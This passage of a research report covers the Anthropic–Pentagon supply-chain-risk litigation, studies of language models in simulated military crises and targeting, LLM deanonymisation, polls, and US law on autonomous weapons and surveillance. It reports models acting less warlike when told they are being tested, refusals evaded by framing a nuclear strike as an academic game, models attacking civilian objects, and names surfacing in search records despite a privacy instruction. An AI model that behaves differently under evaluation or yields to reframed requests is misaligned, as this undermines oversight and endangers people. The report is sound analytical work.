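The government also argued that nobody can inspect a model well enough to be sure what it will do, because war produces situations that tests don't cover. Anthropic openly trains Claude to act on certain values, so a new version could refuse a lawful order in circumstances the testers hadn't thought of, even if everyone at the company wanted it to obey. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges took this point seriously at the hearing on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black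 box".

But every frontier model has this problem, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. The government said it had singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company. Michael cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality of the operation or something else. Amodei had told the department before 27 February that Anthropic did not object to the use.

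If the department had only ended its own contract, Claude might also have remained in products that other contractors sold to the department. The military got Claude largely through companies such as Palantir, so this is a practical argument for a formal exclusion. Lin was unconvinced because Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo and ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to handle unsuitable subcontractors.

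Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the military unsure what it can rely on.

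### Anthropic's case

Anthropic presented its limit on autonomous weapons as a warning that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. Manufacturers routinely give such warnings without trying to command the military. An aircraft maker, for example, publishes the maximum load its plane can carry.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" and that existing law was not written for it. If so, a clause allowing any lawful use would allow uses that are lawful only because no legislator foresaw them. The company also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Someone could accept all this and still think that Congress, rather than a supplier through a contract, should fix the law.

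Anthropic's most effective argument against the designation was that the Pentagon did not need it, because the department could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from another supplier with Anthropic's help. Switching was not easy, since Claude was then the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, but excluding Claude as a security risk did not make it easier.

### The district court's ruling

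Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated § 3252.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it.

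The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause in silence. Lin noted that, by the government's own account, Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause would not have removed the danger. She also noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm.

Her argument from timing is weaker. She emphasised that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, but they also came on the day of Hegseth's deadline, and he had threatened most of them on the 24th if Anthropic refused the clause. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Michael's memo supports both explanations. He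 wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when it took the dispute to the press.

Which explanation is right matters to other developers. If the government punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, another company might be able to keep its limits by negotiating quietly, but that would not help if the government was punishing the refusal itself. Google asked for similar limits in April without a comparable public campaign and accepted non-binding wording. That fits the second explanation, although Google may have cared less about the limits.

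The due process ruling concerned the lack of warning. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had decided a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic's designation differently. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to reach deployed models, which would have shown that Michael's main fear was unfounded before Hegseth acted on it.

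Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them.

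The department had also skipped steps. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government admitted that no statute authorised it.

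She set aside the designation but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court sided with the government early in the case, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The United States had gone to war with Iran less than six weeks before the ruling. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*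 (Foretek, 2026).

In September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the 2018 act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words, and the courts read them very differently.

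| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might do harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
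| Court's reading | Covert, hostile acts | Motive does not matter |
| Evidence of a risk | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Constitution | Retaliation and denial of due process | No breach |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning, citing the opinion. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and dislikes the result. It reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". By these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude by controlling what it will do, and denies the Pentagon a use by declining to allow it. Katsas wrote that the question was what Anthropic does, not why it does it.

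The wording of the 2018 act gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, and someone can extract data without meaning any harm. Congress also wrote "any person", which doesn't limit the law to adversaries. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers usually take such a phrase to cover acts similar to those listed before it.

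Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" and at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", so Anthropic fell outside it. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary incorrectly describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition.) In May she had called the designation "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

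Henderson warned that on the majority's reading a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department finds unreasonably restrictive. That could describe many suppliers, including a software company whose licence caps the number of users. Under the majority's definitions, such a company's main protection is the defence secretary's judgment that its terms do not endanger national security, and the court said it owed that judgment more deference than usual.

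Her words "willing and able" also point to a difference between the two rulings. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Anthropic could still sue for breach of contract, train future models to refuse, or stop supplying them. The majority's result therefore makes most sense if a supplier can manipulate a system through legal and commercial pressure, without altering the system itself.

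Both decisions can stand for now because the courts applied different statutes. Lin's ruling struck down the boycott by contractors and most of the agencies' bans, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found that Hegseth had violated the First and Fifth Amendments, while Katsas wrote that he had not gone beyond any limit set by the act "or the Constitution".

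On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

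The government has a separate appeal before the Ninth Circuit in California against a temporary order that Lin issued in March. Both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. Even if Anthropic wins in every court, the Pentagon can still choose not to buy Claude.

### How contractors reacted

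Lin's temporary order of 26 March blocked the directives after four weeks. In that time, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, many of them worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

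Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. Anthropic stood to gain from a high estimate, but the government offered no competing figure. Even a small part of the estimated loss would exceed the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, so the government could threaten the company with losses far larger than the contract's value.

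Trade associations told Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and a group of former service secretaries filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. After the September ruling, CCIA warned that technology firms would face more uncertainty when working with the national security agencies.

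Such uncertainty did not stop at least seven of the largest companies from agreeing to "any lawful use" on classified networks by 1 May, three weeks after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. Smaller companies with less to gain may have stayed away, in which case punishing one supplier would leave the Pentagon with fewer to choose from. The court papers cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record firms that never bid.

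### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to defend software against attack. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". The district court cited news reports from around that time saying that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

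If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting an Anthropic model while the department's own lawyers were calling the company too untrustworthy to be a supplier. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain this. In June the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a security risk, and the Commerce Department, treating the company's two most advanced models as too valuable to share, ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals.

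The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon still wanted the best model despite its dispute with Anthropic. It could find substitutes for Claude in intelligence work, but officials may have thought that nothing else matched Mythos in cybersecurity.

However, protecting software does not involve mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so officials could accept Mythos without giving way on either limit. Anthropic also covered substantial costs, and accepting free help is weaker evidence of demand than paying for it. The White House, the NSA and Hegseth's office may also have disagreed. The episode is therefore better evidence that the government wanted the capability than that it would now accept Anthropic's terms.

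### Foreign rivalry in the court record

The government hardly mentions China or other rivals in explaining what it did to Anthropic. Michael referred briefly to "the threat environment" in his email asking for trust, a reference Lin called elliptical. The memo justifying the designation was about control, trust and publicity. Foreign adversaries appear mainly in the history of the two laws. Anthropic cited that history to argue that Congress had hostile states in mind, not an American company with a contract dispute.

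The court records are some evidence that rivalry with China did not directly prompt the designation. Government lawyers had to show a serious national security interest, and claiming that Anthropic's limits put American forces behind China's would have been an obvious way to do it. Lin's 59-page decision does not mention any such argument. The threat the appeals judges had in mind in April was the war already in progress with Iran, which is not a competitor in frontier AI.

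Rivalry may still have created the demand. Hegseth's January memo, which made the clause mandatory, presented military AI as a race. The question in court was whether he could lawfully exclude one supplier, so his lawyers did not have to defend that premise or explain why he wanted frontier models.

Anthropic's outside supporters in the D.C. Circuit included some who worry about China, among them ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, and Saif Khan, a specialist in chip export controls. Similarly, among developers, belief in the rivalry has not reliably predicted who will give up limits.

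The case establishes that, at least once, the department asked a developer to drop its limits, threatened it when it refused, and carried out the main threat within three days. It cannot establish how often the Pentagon makes such threats, because a company that gives in has no reason to sue. The evidence is also selective, because the government compiled the official file and Anthropic's executives supplied much of the rest, though the government did not challenge most of their account. The record includes Michael's emails to Amodei, but if China's progress influenced the decision, the proof is more likely to be in what Michael wrote to his colleagues.

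## Experiments with models in military tasks and surveys of opinion

Researchers have tested versions of Anthropic's two technical arguments, that frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that AI makes lawfully collected data far more revealing. They have done much less to test whether news of a rival's progress makes people want more military AI.

### Simulated crises

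In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for countries in simulated conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. It also reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

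Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one.

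Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lesser choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without, so a tester who tried only the open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. However, Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, and 21 games is a small sample. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory instead of compromise.

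For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play long games, which let the team collect about 380,000 answers. The researchers came from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells language models for military planning. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

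The models were often inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. If the models were equally consistent on every prompt, that figure would imply that they gave their most common answer about 84.5 percent of the time (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43), and at least four answers would match on about 83 percent of prompts. The actual figure was 67 percent, so the inconsistency is concentrated in certain scenarios, where the models' answers are closer to random. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary, and a military could choose a stricter one to make the answers more repeatable, though not necessarily better.

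Models also respond differently when they are told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt included a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 once it was added. A safety test that states its purpose can therefore make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use. The Pentagon's tests, which imitate real tasks, should avoid this problem as long as the model can't distinguish them from real use.

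Refusals depend on wording too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A developer that relies on refusals to enforce its limits should expect users to find such wordings, even by accident.

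### From crisis games to targeting

A model in Payne's simulation plays a head of state and works only from text, whereas an officer using Maven works with images, intelligence reports and colleagues to make decisions about a particular building or vehicle. The crisis games therefore provide little evidence of how well a model would help with targeting or battle management. Two other studies are more relevant to those tasks.

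Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose actions, including targets, in 90 simulated conflicts. All three attacked civilian objects, in breach of international humanitarian law. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with average expected civilian casualties, by Drinkall's measure, rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave.

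*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best closed models mostly kept to the law, but small models designed for devices in the field broke it at rates approaching 70 percent. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed a model to save memory or withheld information from it. Models broke the law less often when they wrote out their reasoning first.

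The result for small models matters most for autonomous weapons that have to work without a link to a data centre, but it is weak evidence about Claude. The study also doesn't compare the models with trained officers facing the same decisions under the same pressure, which a commander would want to see. Because people also hit the wrong targets, a model with a high error rate could still be an improvement.

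### People checking an algorithm's advice

Developers and the Pentagon both rely on human supervision to catch a model's mistakes. But people can trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its advice when it is right, which they call algorithm aversion. Both tendencies have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that errors in the Patriot missile's identification system contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

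Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. People with some background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice 25 percent of the time, more often than those who knew least about AI (20 percent) or most (16 percent).

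Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer in these rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft to begin with, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for that.

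The results are encouraging for the Pentagon, which could train its staff to be sceptical, but there are reasons to expect worse results in practice. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right, and a useful military system would be right far more than half the time. The adviser in the experiment also gave only a short verdict about a picture that participants could see, whereas a language model gives fluent reasons, often about more documents than its user has time to read. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that existing ways of measuring overreliance do not suit language models well. There seem to be no public experiments in which military staff check a language model's recommendations.

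### Identifying people from public data

Three studies measured how often language models could name an anonymous person by searching public sources. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used online profiles and interviews with scientists. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) used simulated phone location records based on volunteers' real homes and workplaces. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used invented interviews based on real people.

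| Study | Material | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 profiles from the forum Hacker News | 67% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 27% |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 simulated location records | 42% |
| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews | Up to 48% |

Some of these people were easier to find than most people would be. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, though the researchers removed those links for the experiment. The people behind the invented interviews had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The location study did not select volunteers for their online presence, but it was small and relied partly on a Swiss register of buildings.

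The models made identification much cheaper. Thees and colleagues spent an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes of unattended computing per person. They cite a commercial dataset with location records from 12 million American phones. At that price, trying to identify the user of every phone would cost about $27 million, a small sum for the Pentagon. The pipeline gave a wrong name for one of the 43 volunteers, and at the same rate it would wrongly name about 280,000 people across the 12 million phones. This is a very rough estimate, since one error is too few to establish a rate and public directories might block so many searches.

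Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly find the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a lower cost. This supports Anthropic's argument about the law, because having to follow people one at a time used to limit how much lawful surveillance a government could do. But the researchers did not test the models on a government's own data, which may already include names, or compare them with the specialised software an intelligence agency might have.

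Wen and Li also tested a safeguard by instructing the models to protect privacy, which cut their accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent on the transcripts used for that test. However, in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches. A customer who kept the search records could read the name there, so a refusal in the final answer would not be enough to enforce a ban on surveillance.

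### Polls on developers' limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53 percent thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent thought companies must give the military full access. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported the companies' right to set such restrictions.

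The question's wording did not quite match the dispute. It referred to "domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons", while Anthropic objected only to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The alternative was that companies should have to provide "full access to ensure national security", which sounds more sweeping than access for lawful uses. More people might have sided with the Pentagon if the wording had included its promise to obey the law.

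ITIF reports that 50 percent of people who had heard of the dispute called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 35 percent called it necessary for national security. Republicans in that group leaned the other way, by 44 to 39 percent. Later polls also favoured the company. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), whose title states its main result, comes from ARI, an advocacy group that had criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

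Dislike of autonomous weapons extends beyond the United States. In January 2026, before the ultimatum, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People were more willing to accept AI that only advised or that needed a human's approval. The best predictor of support across all six uses was a general belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

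### Does a rival's progress change opinion?

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when people were asked to suppose that other countries would develop them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that defence officials make much the same argument about China. The rise in support is the most direct sign that rivalry can raise demand, but the question asked people to imagine a rival's success rather than giving them facts about one. It also concerned weapons in general rather than frontier models.

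By contrast, a randomised experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann found that the type of enemy had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. They told participants in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They did not vary how advanced the enemy's AI was, so an AI race could still affect support.

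GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment that gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. The report called for research on how accurate information about the two countries' capabilities changes opinion. No published experiment seems to have given people such information and then measured their support for military use of frontier models. Researchers could run one without deceiving anyone, because published estimates differ on how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier. They could give one group the lowest estimate and another the highest, then ask both whether the Pentagon should accept developers' limits. Ideally, the participants would include officials, because they negotiate the contracts.

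### What the experiments mean for developers' limits

Most of the crisis simulations concern advice to leaders, which Anthropic's two limits allow. If a model's tendency to escalate is a reason to restrict it, the restriction should also cover some of the planning work that Anthropic was willing to support. There is less direct evidence for the limit on fully autonomous weapons, because none of these experiments put a frontier model in control of a real weapon.

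The experiments also do not show that a developer should be the one to set the limit. Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, so a careful buyer could reduce the risk by testing models and choosing between them. The models' inconsistency supports the government's case, since a model that changes its answer with the wording of a question might also refuse a lawful order.

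The identification studies give developers firmer support because they measure something close to what Anthropic warned about. As models improve and identification becomes cheaper, the argument based on these studies will get stronger, while the argument that autonomous weapons are too unreliable will get weaker.

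## Existing law and the question of who should set the limits

Under an all-lawful-uses clause, existing law is the only limit on how the military uses a model. American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and agencies buy data about Americans that they would need a court order to demand from a phone company.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them.

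The Pentagon has never clearly defined how much judgment is appropriate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American diplomats have argued in UN talks that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. On that view, an officer who knows that only enemy tanks are in a valley exercises judgment by releasing a drone there for half an hour, even if the drone picks out the tanks by itself. Releasing the same drone over a town might not be acceptable.

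Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can finish its attacks within a set time and area, and that it stops or waits for an operator if it can't. The current under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the three officials who approve development.

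Weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against a sudden attack do not need this review if an operator supervises them, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The exemption for ships covers almost exactly the example the government used against Anthropic, of a warship with missiles approaching. The Pentagon evidently regards such defence as one of the least troubling uses of autonomy, so a developer that forbids it is much stricter than the department.

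The directive covers only weapons, so much of what a frontier model does in targeting falls outside it. A model that proposes fifty targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has ten seconds to review each one.

The directive is also only policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. In June, Trump ordered an update by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it. In the meantime, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the directive's requirements.

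The laws of war apply whatever the Pentagon's policy is. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules bind the United States through custom and the treaties it has joined. But none of them requires a human decision on each attack, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A commander who released a weapon that could not tell a school bus from a troop carrier would break the law in a busy city, but perhaps not on the open ocean. "All lawful uses" therefore includes fully autonomous weapons, provided they pass the Pentagon's review and are reliable enough for where commanders use them.

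### Surveillance law

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant before it searches someone's home or reads their messages. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose most of this protection for records they hand to a company, such as bank statements or the numbers they dial. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records from the phone company. The justices called their decision narrow and left national security aside. No Supreme Court ruling seems to settle whether an agency may buy similar records without a warrant.

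The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. To tap the phone of someone in the country, the government must persuade a special court that the person is probably working for a foreign power. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This surveillance also picks up the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The act mostly covers intercepting communications and compelling companies to hand over data, and it barely addresses agencies that buy records from willing sellers.

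Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most other intelligence work, and a president can rewrite it without Congress. The order lets agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures approved by the attorney general. The Pentagon's 2016 procedures treat information as publicly available if the public can get it by subscription or purchase.

The Pentagon has used this freedom. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. The agency kept the American records separate, and staff had received permission to search them five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency acknowledged in 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the content.

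Federal law forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers, which often get their data from apps. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to close this gap, but the Senate never passed the bill. That same month, Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries, but brokers may still sell such data to the Pentagon, including records of where Americans sleep.

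### A worked example

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office suspects that a foreign spy service is recruiting people near a naval base. The office buys a month of location records for every phone in the area and has a frontier model combine them with public posts.

| Step | Does current law allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the location records | Probably | The Pentagon counts data on sale as publicly available, but a court might extend *Carpenter* to purchases |
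| Gather public posts by people in the area | Yes, for an authorised mission | The office may not do it solely to monitor lawful speech |
| Work out who owns each phone from where it spends the night, then match owners to posts | Probably | No statute specifically forbids combining data that the office obtained lawfully |
| Summarise each person's movements, friends, health and religion | Uncertain | The information must serve the mission, and Pentagon procedures call for extra safeguards for large or sensitive collections |
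| List everyone who attended a protest | No, if the purpose is to monitor the protest | The First Amendment and the Privacy Act of 1974 protect lawful protest |
| Read a suspect's private messages | Only with a court order | The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply |

The office needs a judge's approval only at the last step. By then, it may have profiled tens of thousands of people to find a handful of recruits, which is mass domestic surveillance by most definitions. Current law restricts collecting data much more than analysing it, so it gives little protection now that models have made analysis easy.

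Whether the office may list protesters depends on its purpose, which only the officials know for certain. They could ask the model for possible threats to the base and get a list that includes everyone who protested outside it. The model would have the same data whatever their purpose.

The government can reply that counterintelligence exists to catch spies near bases, and that lawyers and inspectors general supervise such work. A ban on combining the data could also protect the spies. But many of these supervisors belong to the same department, and the people whose data the model analyses would probably never find out, so they could not challenge it in court.

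Developers' terms would matter in this example. Anthropic's limit would forbid the profiling if it counted as mass surveillance, and OpenAI's amended contract probably forbids it too. Google's contract only discourages it, and xAI's leaves the matter to the government's lawyers.

### The fiscal 2026 defence act and the October bill

Congress sets much of its military policy in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed the fiscal 2026 act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The act created a committee to prepare the Pentagon for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including artificial general intelligence (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to the Institute for Law & AI, it also includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, security requirements for the AI systems the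 department buys, and a provision on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy.

On surveillance, section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its "lawfulness" and "trustworthiness", according to Tech Policy Press. An agency could meet this requirement and still build the profiles in the example above. The provisions give Congress and the Pentagon more information about military AI but put few limits on its use.

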